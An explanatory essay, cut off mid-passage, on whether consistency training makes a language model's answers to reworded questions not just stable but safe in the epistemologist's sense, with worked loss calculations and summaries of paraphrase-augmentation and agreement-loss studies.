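# Does consistency training turn a language model's lucky answers into knowledge?

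## What is the difference between a stable answer and a safe one?

Consistency training is a family of methods that teach a language model to give the same answer however a user words or frames a question. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives (the prompt). Rewording the prompt may change the continuation even when the meaning is the same. Engineers mostly see this as a reliability problem, but epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, would also question whether the model knows the answer. A model that answers one wording correctly and the next one wrongly seems to have got the first right by luck, and most epistemologists hold that a belief true by luck is not knowledge.

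Consistency training removes the variation in a model's answers. To tell whether it also removes the luck, we need to distinguish stable answers from safe ones. A stable answer stays the same when someone rewords or reframes the question without changing its meaning, and it may be true or false. A safe answer is true and could not easily have been false. A model that repeats the same mistake under every wording gives stable answers but no safe ones, so the question is what else a stable answer needs to be safe.

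Philosophers' conditions for knowledge apply to beliefs, and it is unclear whether language models have beliefs. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes unified criteria for a model's "beliefs" as still underdeveloped. This report therefore uses answers, which anyone can read and grade, in place of beliefs. However, a model may output an answer that it does not believe, on a richer account of belief.

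### One question in five wordings

Take the question of which city is the capital of the Netherlands. The answer is Amsterdam, but the Dutch government sits in The Hague, which makes The Hague a tempting mistake. Here are five ways to ask:

1. What is the capital of the Netherlands?
2. Which city is the Dutch capital?
3. Name the capital city of the Netherlands.
4. The Netherlands has which city as its capital?
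5. Could you tell me which city serves as the capital of the Netherlands?

Suppose a model answers "Amsterdam" to the first three and "The Hague" to the last two. The example is invented, and a large current model would be unlikely to get it wrong, but real cases follow the same pattern.

Accuracy, the usual score, is the share of questions a model gets right when each is asked in a single wording. A benchmark would mark this model right if it used wording 1 and wrong if it used wording 4. The agreement rate is the share of pairs of equivalent prompts on which the model gives the same answer. Five wordings make ten pairs, and the answers match in four of them (three pairs of Amsterdams and one of The Hagues), so the rate is 40%. Robust accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly under every wording tested, so the model gets no credit for this question. If the model had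 answered "The Hague" all five times, its agreement rate would be 100%, but its robust accuracy would still be zero.

The tester has to check that each rewording asks the same question. "In which city does the Dutch government sit?" looks like a sixth wording, but it is a different question with a different right answer. Including it would penalise a model for answering both questions correctly.

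Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, designed their test with this danger in mind. They took factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA and mathematics questions from GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a filter removed any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, since those would hardly test anything. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same thing as the original, and a separate classifier had to find that each implied the other. Five human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic judgment in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Thirteen models then answered the questions with random sampling switched off, so any difference between two answers came from the wording.

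Judges labelled each factual answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the label for the original wording differs from the most common label across the paraphrases. Overall accuracy typically changed by less than five percentage points, but the mismatch rate reached 23.26%, for the smallest model (Qwen-3 0.6B) on MATH-500. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both on the original wordings and by majority vote over the paraphrases, even though 23.12% of its labels changed, because the questions it gained and lost cancelled out.

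These figures compare labels, which is coarser than comparing answers. A model that says "The Hague" to one wording and "Rotterdam" to another is incorrect both times, so it counts as consistent. For the mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues also compared the numbers themselves. Given two randomly drawn wordings of a GSM8K problem, Qwen-3 0.6B gets the same right-or-wrong label 77% of the time but the same number only 58% of the time. Their draw can pick the same wording twice, which raises the agreement rate a little. The Dutch example would come out at 52% instead of 40%. *RoParQ* (2025) also misses disagreement among wrong answers, because it scores consistency by the standard deviation of a model's accuracy over three wordings, which is zero when all three answers are wrong.

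Robust accuracy falls well below ordinary accuracy even in the stronger models. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording and 25.0% correctly in all wordings; on TruthfulQA the figures were 76.3% and 58.5%. All thirteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models in the Qwen-3 family were more consistent, so newer systems may well do better. Letting a model reason at length before it answers helped on average, but Qwen-3 8B's mismatch rate fell from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA and rose from 16.3% to 20.2% on SimpleQA.

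### Four kinds of answer

An answer can be stable or unstable and true or false, which gives four kinds of answer. The last column estimates how common each kind is for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. Faghih and colleagues found that 33.9% of the questions the model got right in the original wording drew more than one label across the paraphrases, compared with 42.1% of the others. The shares follow by multiplication from these two figures and the 38.3% accuracy.

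| Kind of answer | In the Dutch example | GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | "Amsterdam" to all five wordings | about 25% |
| Fragile and right | "Amsterdam" to the present wording, "The Hague" to another | about 13% |
| Stable and wrong | "The Hague" to all five wordings | about 36% |
| Fragile and wrong | "The Hague" to the present wording, "Amsterdam" to another | about 26% |

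The two lower rows include questions that the model declined to answer. The 36% overestimates stable mistakes, because two different wrong answers get the same label. Even so, stable mistakes are common, and an ordinary accuracy score combines the first two rows.

Whether fragile answers show knowledge is open to dispute. Faghih and colleagues take a single correct answer among the paraphrases as strong evidence that the model has the knowledge and fails to retrieve it, because blind guessing would almost never pick the right city out of thousands. But a model is usually choosing between two or three plausible cities, as in the Dutch example, and with several wordings to try, one correct answer is then much weaker evidence. The results of their own remedy give some support to this doubt. When models wrote paraphrases of a question before answering it, six of seven gave more correct answers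 on a part of SimpleQA. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% correct to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions.

### What philosophers mean by safety

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* illustrates lucky true belief with Dylan, a card player who correctly guesses that the top card of a freshly shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts. Dylan's belief is true, but it isn't knowledge. A belief can also be true by luck when it rests on evidence that people reasonably rely on. In a case from Bertrand Russell, someone looks at a clock that reads noon and correctly concludes that it is noon, although the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier.

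Philosophers call it veritic luck when an answer is true by luck, given how the person or model produced it. Luck in acquiring good evidence is different. Someone who happens to glance at a working clock is lucky to have looked but still knows the time.

The safety condition is an attempt to define veritic luck precisely enough to exclude it. Its best-known defenders are Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains how their versions differ. On Sosa's version, if the person were to believe the proposition, it would be true. On Williamson's, someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Pritchard requires a true belief that could not easily have been false while resting on the same basis, which he defines in terms of possible worlds, or ways things might have gone. The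 belief must be true in most nearby worlds where the person forms a belief on the matter in the same way, and in all of the very nearest ones. Williamson and Sosa allow no error in any close world. The belief based on the stopped clock fails all three versions, since the person might easily have looked a few minutes earlier and been wrong. An earlier rival condition, Robert Nozick's sensitivity, requires that the person would not have held the belief (for a model, would not have given the answer) if it had been false.

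Whether an answer counts as safe depends on how one sets two variables. One is closeness, or how different a situation can be and still count. Nobody has an exact rule for it, and Williamson accepts that the matter is circular, because whether a case is similar enough depends partly on whether one is inclined to credit the person with knowledge. He and Pritchard both distinguish closeness from probability. Someone with a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose but, on the usual view, does not know that the ticket will lose, because a world in which it wins would differ from this one only by a few numbered balls. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) disputes that thinking in worlds has any advantage over thinking in probabilities here. If Pritchard is right, though, answering correctly under 99% of wordings is not enough to make a model's answer safe, because the remaining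 1% may be very close cases.

The other variable is the basis, the method or process that produces the answer, which we hold fixed when asking whether the answer could easily have been false. Williamson distinguishes bases finely. Someone who sees a pencil on a desk from a metre away knows it is there, even if they would make mistakes from the far end of a long room, because seeing a distant blur is a different basis. A language model's basis might be the finished model responding to any prompt, the finished model responding to questions about capitals, or the whole process from the start of training to the answer. We lack a principled way to choose among these, a difficulty epistemologists call the generality problem.

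Some epistemologists don't accept that knowledge requires safety. *Safety*, a chapter in the book *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*, discusses a case that Juan Comesaña offered in 2005 as an example of knowledge without it. Sosa later stopped defending the plain safety condition. Safety is still the most widely used account of what it means for a belief not to be true by accident, and it suits language models because a tester can vary the prompt and check the answers.

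### When stability gives safety

Sosa's version of the definition would count a model's fragile right answer as safe. A model might answer "Amsterdam" to some wordings of a question about the capital of the Netherlands and "The Hague" to others. Rewording the question doesn't change the capital, so "Amsterdam" is true in every situation where the model says it. The situations where the model says "The Hague" don't count against that answer, because they involve a different proposition.

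Epistemologists know this difficulty from mathematics, where truths hold in every possible world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. The toss selects the first, which could not have been false, but the person does not know it. The article *Global Safety* observes that beliefs in necessary truths trivially satisfy the plain safety condition. Pritchard and Williamson respond by also counting errors about other propositions reached by the same method. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that Pritchard's repair fails, but a safety condition for language models must count errors in other answers in some such way. A model's answer is therefore safe if it is true and the answers the model gives on the same basis in close situations are also true, even if they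 differ from the original answer.

A short proof using that definition connects stability to safety. Let $W$ be a set of wordings that all ask the same question, let $a^*$ be the true answer, and let $f(w)$ be the model's answer to wording $w$.

- Rewording leaves the fact unchanged, so $a^*$ is the true answer to every $w$ in $W$.
- Suppose the model is right once: $f(w_0) = a^*$ for some $w_0$ in $W$.
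- Suppose its answer is invariant across the set: $f(w) = f(w_0)$ for every $w$ in $W$.
- Then $f(w) = a^*$ for every $w$ in $W$.

Now suppose the close situations are those in which the user picks another wording from $W$, and the basis is the finished model. The model's answer is true in each of those situations, so it is safe relative to $W$. Robust accuracy measures this limited kind of safety because it counts the questions on which the model's answers are right and stay the same across the tested wordings.

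A safe answer is guaranteed to be stable only if the model never declines to answer. If a model says "Amsterdam" to three wordings and declines to answer the other two, its answer is not stable, but it is still safe relative to those five wordings because none of them gets a false answer. Philosophers similarly hold that a pedestrian who sees a car coming knows that it is coming, even if she might easily have been looking at a squirrel and formed no belief about the car.

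The proof supposes that the model's original answer is true and that the answer is invariant across every wording in the set. Consistency training aims at the second supposition, and it can make the answer invariant. If the original answer is true, invariance makes the answer true for every wording. If the original answer is false, the same argument with "false" in place of "true" shows that the answer is false for every wording. Whether training spreads truth or error therefore depends on the first supposition, which needs support from somewhere else.

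Even if both suppositions hold, an answer that is safe relative to $W$ may still be unsafe, because $W$ may leave out close situations in which the model would answer wrongly. Faghih and colleagues present their figures as lower bounds on instability, since their paraphrases cannot cover all the ways people ask questions. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which uses a model trained to write paraphrases that expose factual failures, reports separately how many questions fail under one paraphrase and how many fail under at least one of five. A question can pass the first test and fail the second. The wordings that cause failures are also hard to identify in advance. In the same work, the paraphrases that broke a model's answer had much the same length and grammatical complexity as those that did not. Some close situations are not rewordings at all, such as one where the user mentions a mistaken opinion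 before asking.

The other gap concerns how the answer came to be right. When the wavering Dutch model goes through consistency training, an accident of the procedure, such as the order of the training examples, might decide whether it settles on Amsterdam or The Hague. If it settles on Amsterdam, it will then give the right answer under every wording, but it will have reached that answer much as the coin-tosser reached 714. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Epistemic luck* raises a related worry about the safety account in general. A true belief about something that could hardly have been otherwise is automatically safe, but it can still be true by the sort of luck that excludes knowledge. Whether safety relative to the wordings suffices for knowledge therefore depends partly on whether the basis includes the training run.

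### What consistency training minimises

For a rewording $T$ that preserves meaning, Faghih and colleagues write the ideal as $f(x) = f(T(x))$: the same output for a prompt and for its rewording. Training cannot impose such an equation directly, so it penalises departures from it. In its general form the penalty, or consistency loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,x'}\big[\, d\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x')\big) \big].$$

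Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $x$ and $x'$ are two versions of one input. The output $f_\theta(x)$ is usually a probability distribution over possible next words, though some methods compare the model's internal activations instead. The function $d$ measures how far apart the two outputs are and is zero when they are the same. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all pairs in the training data. Training changes $\theta$ step by step to lower this average.

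The formula has no term for truth. Truth can enter only through the target, which is the output that training pulls the others towards. A target can come from four places. The first is an outside source of truth, such as a reference work that gives "Amsterdam" as the answer to all five wordings. In the second, there is no fixed target and the two outputs move towards each other, so answering "The Hague" to all five wordings satisfies the loss as well as answering "Amsterdam" to all five.

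The third source is the model's own answer to a clean prompt, meaning the question without an irrelevant cue. If the cued prompt adds "I'm fairly sure it's The Hague", training pulls the model's answer towards the one it gives without that cue. The fourth is the majority answer, the most frequent one over several samples or wordings. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of target a pseudo-label because the model produced it itself. In the Dutch example, three of the five answers are Amsterdam, and training would make all five right. If one of those three had been The Hague instead, the same procedure would have trained the model to answer "The Hague" every time.

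## What does training on correct answers in many wordings achieve?

A trainer who already has a verified answer to a question can use it as the training target for every wording of that question. Researchers call this paraphrase augmentation, and it has four steps:

1. Start from a question with a verified answer and generate several rewordings, usually with another language model.
2. Discard the rewordings that change the meaning.
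3. Attach the verified answer to each version that remains.
4. Fine-tune the model on these pairs, which means training an existing model further on a small set of chosen examples.

The filtering matters because the answer was verified only for the original wording and may be false for a rewording that asks something else. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, checked rewordings by three models and put their precision at 93% for Vicuna-7B and 95% for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which implies that 5% to 7% were faulty. Automatic filters catch some faulty rewordings but miss others. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, kept only rewordings that scored above 0.85 on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, but "set a reminder" still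 passed as a rewording of "create an alarm".

### The loss for one question

Fine-tuning of this kind uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The loss is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose a trainer uses three wordings of the question about the Dutch capital. Before training, the model gives "Amsterdam" a probability of 0.9 on the first wording, 0.6 on the second and 0.2 on the third, and "The Hague" has the rest each time. (The numbers are made up, and the example treats each answer as a single word.) The average loss is

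$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{1}{3}\,(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.6 + \ln 0.2) = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(0.105 + 0.511 + 1.609) \approx 0.742.$$

The third wording accounts for 72% of the total, so training changes the model most where it is wrong. If the three probabilities rise to 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.127 and the model's most probable answer is now "Amsterdam" under all three wordings.

No term in this loss compares one wording with another. The answers end up agreeing because training moves each of them towards the same target. If the model had given "Amsterdam" a probability of 0.01 under every wording, its answers would have agreed perfectly, but the loss would have been 4.605, about six times higher than in the example. A loss that measures only disagreement would have been zero.

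Paraphrase augmentation therefore helps satisfy both assumptions of the proof in the previous section, that the original answer is true and that the answer stays the same across wordings. It would spread a false label just as well. The trained answer also depends on the facts, unlike the result of a coin toss. If the Dutch capital had been The Hague, a reference work would have listed The Hague, and the same procedure would have taught the model that answer instead. An answer trained this way is therefore sensitive, provided that its basis includes the source of the labels and the training run. The finished model alone would still answer "Amsterdam" if the Dutch moved their capital tomorrow.

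### Adding a term for agreement

Some researchers suspected that training on labels alone wastes information, because the trainer also knows which inputs are rewordings of each other. Qiang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to identify what a voice assistant's user wants (the intent) and which words supply details such as a time. When they replaced some words in the test requests with synonyms, intent accuracy fell from 89.2% to 76.8% on MASSIVE, a benchmark of such requests.

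Their remedy, prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL), has a loss with three terms:

$$\text{loss} = a\,H_{\text{original}} + b\,H_{\text{altered}} + c\,D.$$

$H_{\text{original}}$ is the cross-entropy on the original request, $H_{\text{altered}}$ is the cross-entropy on the altered request with the same label, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions lie from their midpoint and is zero when they are identical. In the Dutch example, if the first wording is the original (0.9 for "Amsterdam") and the third is the altered version (0.2), the midpoint probability is 0.55 and the divergence is 0.275. With all weights at 1, the total loss is 0.105 + 1.609 + 0.275 = 1.99.

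Qiang and colleagues also trained models with one of the terms left out. The table shows the share of the lost intent accuracy that each version recovered. Oronyms are phrases that sound alike, such as "mi moore" for "me more", and imitate speech recognition errors.

| Terms in the loss | Added examples | Oronyms | Synonyms | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels and agreement | 3,000–6,000 | 5% | 13% | 9% |
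| Original labels and labels on altered requests | 3,000–6,000 | 46% | 60% | 31% |
| All three | 3,000–6,000 | 47% | 73% | 57% |
| Original labels and labels on altered requests | about 50,000 | 45% | 71% | 57% |

Most of the recovery came from labeling the altered requests. The agreement term did very little without those labels, but adding it to them helped about as much as using ten times the data. The term helped more with picking out the details of a request. On that task, the full loss recovered 85% of the drop caused by synonyms, while labels alone recovered 47%, or 53% with the larger dataset.

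### Ranking answers against the verified one

Zhao and colleagues tried another addition in the same year, called consistency alignment. They began with ordinary paraphrase augmentation, rewording the instructions for 700 language tasks and copying the verified response to each version. The fine-tuned model then answered the reworded instructions and graded its own answers, giving 0 to the wrong type of answer, 1 to the right type but an incorrect answer, and 2 to a correct one. They paired each correct answer with each lower-scoring one and used the ranking loss $\max(0,\, p_i - p_j)$, where $p_i$ is the model's log-probability for the worse answer and $p_j$ its log-probability for the better one. The loss is positive only when the model assigns the worse answer a higher probability. Zhao and colleagues describe the grades as self-rewards, but the grading prompt contained the verified response,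 so the model still relied on outside information about which answers were correct.

They tested the models on 56 tasks that were not in the training data. GPT-4 judged whether pairs of answers agreed, and ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap in wording, measured closeness to the verified response. For Vicuna-7B the results were:

| Training | Agreement rate | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0.13 |
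| Fine-tuning on one wording per instruction | 71% | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuning on reworded instructions | 78% | 0.38 |
| The same, then ranking | 83% | 0.41 |

Rewording the instructions raised agreement by seven percentage points but barely changed the match with the verified responses. Fine-tuning of any sort produced nearly all the improvement in that match. Agreement was also a poor guide to which models were more correct. Before any training, Vicuna-13B had an agreement rate of 80% but a ROUGE-L of only 0.16. Llama 2 13B, after fine-tuning on reworded instructions, had a lower agreement rate (76%) but twice the ROUGE-L (0.33).

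The researchers also graded some answers by hand. Where the fully trained Vicuna-13B and the version without the ranking stage gave different answers, the fully trained model's was better in 31% of cases, worse in 9%, and tied in the rest. The ranking stage therefore seems to have made the answers better as well as more consistent, although the sample was small and the researchers were judging their own method.

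### Learning a fact or learning a list of phrasings

Cross-entropy falls to zero whether the model learns which city is the Dutch capital or learns only to answer "Amsterdam" to three separate strings of words. In the second case, its answers are safe relative to the training wordings but might easily be wrong on a new one. Only wordings and questions outside the training set can distinguish the two cases.

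*User as Engram* (2026) tests the simplest case on a small scale. Its method writes a fact about a user into a model through a local edit tied to one phrasing. Across four facts with five phrasings each, the model answered half of the other phrasings correctly on average after a single edit. The best fact carried over to four phrasings out of five and the worst to one. Phrasings that ended with the same words as the trained one got correct answers, while those built differently mostly failed. Writing the fact in all five phrasings raised the score to 100%, but by then none of the five was new. The edits seem to have stored something much like a list of phrasings, though the test covered only four facts and such edits are far narrower than fine-tuning.

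O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, ran a much larger test with fine-tuning. They invented facts for the models to learn, so that none could have appeared in their earlier training data. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained some models on a single statement of the fact in two fixed formats, and others on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with the common belief it contradicts.

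The test questions were new to both groups, and some required the model to use the fact. One asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A strict grader accepted only the right conclusion, that the vessel would melt, while a lenient grader also accepted an answer that just stated the melting behaviour. Models trained on the single repeated statement scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under the lenient grader than under the strict one, so they could often recite the fact without being able to apply it. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

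Some of the varied examples worked through consequences of the fact, which might have given the models practice at what the test measured. O'Neill and colleagues therefore trained a version on 24 prompts that only asked for the fact or reworded it. The gap still shrank from 27.4 points to 5.4. Extending the training on the repeated statement to 192 steps did not consistently improve results on the questions that required using the fact. Varied wording appears to teach something that repetition does not, and it seems closer to knowing the fact than to memorizing a list of answers.

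These facts are invented, and most of them contradict real ones, but the models still learned to apply them flexibly. Success on new questions is therefore evidence that a model has absorbed the content of a label, whether or not the label is correct.

A model can also quickly lose what it has learned this way. When O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts one after another, it later answered 46% of questions about the earlier facts correctly if every fact came with varied examples, and 1% if every fact came as a repeated statement. The difference came from how they taught the later facts. In a separate experiment with ten later facts, strict accuracy on an original fact was 44% to 48% when the later facts came with varied examples and 8% to 9% when they came as repeated statements, regardless of how the original was taught. If the next round of training counts as a close situation,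 many of these answers would be unsafe.

### New questions

Training a model to name the Dutch capital in response to many wordings cannot teach it the capital of Australia. At most it can teach the model to answer equivalent wordings alike, and this may carry over to questions about Australia. Because the training includes no correct answers to those questions, greater consistency should help if the model already tends to answer Canberra, but could make the mistake more stable if it tends to answer Sydney. Results on unseen questions therefore need separate figures for accuracy and agreement.

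*RoParQ* has both. The benchmark contains about 10,300 multiple-choice questions from four older datasets, each in its original wording and in one rewording each by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To find hard cases, its author gave every question to Llama-3.1-8B in eight different orders of the options. A question entered the benchmark only if the model got one or two of the three wordings right in all eight orders. The consistency score, XParaCon, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation in accuracy across the three wordings:

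$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{SD}_i\Big).$$

Each additional point means the average spread has halved. Each training example contained a question, a rewording of it, and instructions to restate the question, write a paraphrase, and check that the same option was right under both. The test questions came from the same sources, but none was in the training set.

| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: XParaCon | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: XParaCon |
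|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.19 → 2.63 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.92 → 2.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.66 → 2.85 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.73 → 2.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.85 → 2.92 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.49 → 4.86 |

On general knowledge, accuracy and consistency both rose in all three models. Llama's consistency improved the most, equivalent to a fall in the average spread from about 22 percentage points to 16. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but less consistent. Before training, Mistral got about a third of the mathematics questions right but still had a better consistency score than Llama, because consistent mistakes do not lower the score.

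Two features of the design probably make the training look more effective than it is. The fine-tuned models were tested with a prompt telling them to paraphrase the question before answering, while the original models had a plain prompt, so the prompt may account for part of the gain. The benchmark also consists of questions on which the original Llama-3.1-8B wavered. Almost any change to that model would shift some of its wavering to questions outside the benchmark and so raise its score. This second problem doesn't affect Mistral and Qwen, and their gains on general knowledge are smaller.

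In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 reworded each question in four ways, answered every version, and shortened the answers to a word or two. It then chose the best answer for each version from a list that also included the verified one. The paper then trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on the results. These labels are weaker than verified ones because GPT-4 could choose a wrong answer even when the verified one was in the list.

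Raj and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models were more than twice as consistent as the originals. On one measure, a classifier's estimate of how far one answer implies another, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 0.22 to 0.53 on held-out TruthfulQA questions. Full fine-tuning without the GPT-4 procedure raised it to 0.50, so the rewordings account for about a tenth of the gain.

Fine-tuning can also make answers look more consistent merely by making their style more uniform. To check for this, people labelled answers from Llama 2 7B as correct or incorrect, before and after fine-tuning with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small addition to the model's weights. Accuracy was 49.9% for the original model, 52.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 53.1% after fine-tuning on GPT-4's rewordings. Both answers were correct for 32.6%, 32.5% and 34.7% of pairs of rewordings, respectively.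 The gains from training on rewordings are far smaller than a doubling, and the test set was only a tenth of an 817-question benchmark.

The same models also answered questions from three other datasets. Fine-tuning with LoRA on TruthfulQA alone barely improved consistency on these datasets, and it made Llama 2 7B slightly less consistent. Full fine-tuning did improve consistency on them, but it also lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

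### New tasks

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared these methods under equal conditions in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from types of task left out of training. Each dataset came with several prompt templates, which are different wordings or layouts of the same request. In training, the baseline used one template per dataset, and the other methods used many.

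Training on many templates worked better than training on one, especially on the worst template, where ROUGE-L rose from 0.21 to 0.36 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.31 to 0.45 for Qwen3 0.6B. Training the baseline for five times as long did not make up the difference, so the variety mattered. Scores on the best template barely improved (from 0.629 to 0.634 for Llama 3.2 1B), as one would expect if the training mainly spreads answers that the model could already give to a favourable prompt to other wordings. However, several of the methods lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the worst template. Across all methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of performance.

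PPCL often did no better than training on many templates. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the divergence between a model's outputs under different templates, which PPCL's agreement term penalises. For Llama 3.2 1B, on new examples of the trained tasks, the divergence was 0.109 after training on one template, between 0.026 and 0.033 after training on many, and 0.024 with PPCL. On unseen tasks it was 0.070 after training on one template, between 0.080 and 0.084 after training on many, and 0.088 with PPCL. The small model had learned to treat the training templates alike, but this did not make it more consistent on new tasks. Some of the consistency did carry over in Llama 3.1 8B, where training on many templates lowered the divergence on unseen tasks from 0.085 to between 0.058 and 0.068. PPCL did no better, at 0.062. Nobody has run the same comparison on much larger models, where more of the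 consistency may carry over. PPCL might also do better with better tuning, since its agreement term had the same weight for all four models.

The study also compared the parameter updates from different templates of the same example. On 57–64% of the parameters, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions. The conflict was greatest in the early layers, which are closest to the surface form of the text, and declined with depth. One would expect less conflict if the templates only strengthened the same stored fact or skill. But Sadrieh and Štefánik give no comparison figure for prompts that differ in content, so it is hard to judge how much of the conflict is due to wording. Training was most reliable for the worst template when the templates took turns, with one template per update.

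## What does a loss that rewards agreement alone achieve?

Paraphrase augmentation needs verified answers, and most questions have none. Rewordings are much easier to get, because a language model can write any number of them. Since at least 2021, researchers have tried to improve models' answers by penalising only disagreement between wordings. If this worked, they could train on any question, including those nobody can answer yet. But without a verified target, the training can only make a model's answers agree with each other, and they may agree on a right answer or a wrong one.

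### Measuring disagreement

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers under two wordings of a question. Most agreement losses build on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

For each answer $a$, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and weights it by the first. The sum is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose "Amsterdam" has a probability of 0.9 under the first wording and 0.3 under the second, and "The Hague" has the rest. Then

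$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 0.794, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.9} + 0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.1} \approx 1.033.$$

The result depends on the order, so trainers who don't want either wording to be the standard for the other average the two directions. This gives the symmetric KL divergence, here 0.913. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which PPCL uses for its agreement term, is the average KL divergence from the midpoint $M$:

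$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M) \approx \tfrac12(0.226 + 0.184) = 0.205.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, while the KL divergence has no upper limit. A few pairs of sharply conflicting answers can therefore dominate training with KL but not with Jensen–Shannon.

### Where two wordings meet

Before training, the model in this example answers "Amsterdam" to the first wording and "The Hague" to the second. If training moves both distributions to their midpoint, "Amsterdam" has a probability of 0.6 under each wording, and the model is right both times.

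Now suppose the same model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 under one wording of a question about the Australian capital and 0.1 under another, with "Sydney" getting the rest. It again answers one wording correctly and one incorrectly. Training moves both probabilities to the midpoint, 0.4, so the model then answers "Sydney" to both, even under the wording it used to get right.

| Question | Right answer, wording 1 | Right answer, wording 2 | Symmetric KL | Midpoint | Answer after training |
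|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch capital | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.913 | 0.6 | Amsterdam (right) |
| Australian capital | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.913 | 0.4 | Sydney (wrong) |

The loss is the same for both questions. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 for Canberra leave 0.3 and 0.9 for Sydney, which are the Dutch numbers in reverse order, and swapping the names of the two answers does not change the divergence.

The midpoint is a simplification. If training could adjust the two outputs independently, following the slope of the symmetric KL divergence, the Dutch pair would meet at a probability of about 0.7 for the right answer and the Australian pair at about 0.3. With two possible answers, though, the pair still settles on whichever one the model holds more confidently, which is Amsterdam (0.9) over The Hague (0.7) and Sydney (0.9) over Canberra (0.7). On questions where the model's answer changes like this, agreement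 training therefore raises accuracy only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. Training on a model's majority answers has a similar limitation, but it depends on how many of the answers are right instead of how confident the model is in them.

### A model that ignores the question

In practice, training cannot adjust each output independently, because the same parameters process every question. The loss is zero whenever the model gives the same answer to every wording of a question. With 100 questions and two possible answers per question, there are $2^{100}$ ways to assign an answer to each question. All of them have zero loss, but only one gets every question right.

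Some of these solutions don't depend on the questions at all. A model that answers "Yes" to everything agrees with itself perfectly. Training may also reach this solution more easily than a good one, because the model only has to ignore the whole prompt. To become consistent while staying accurate, it has to ignore the phrasing but still use the content.

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) wanted MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, to give the same answer to "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" and "Does this show a pneumothorax?" When they trained it with the symmetric KL divergence alone, it soon answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed, and its accuracy fell to chance.

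They then added the cross-entropy on the right answer for both wordings:

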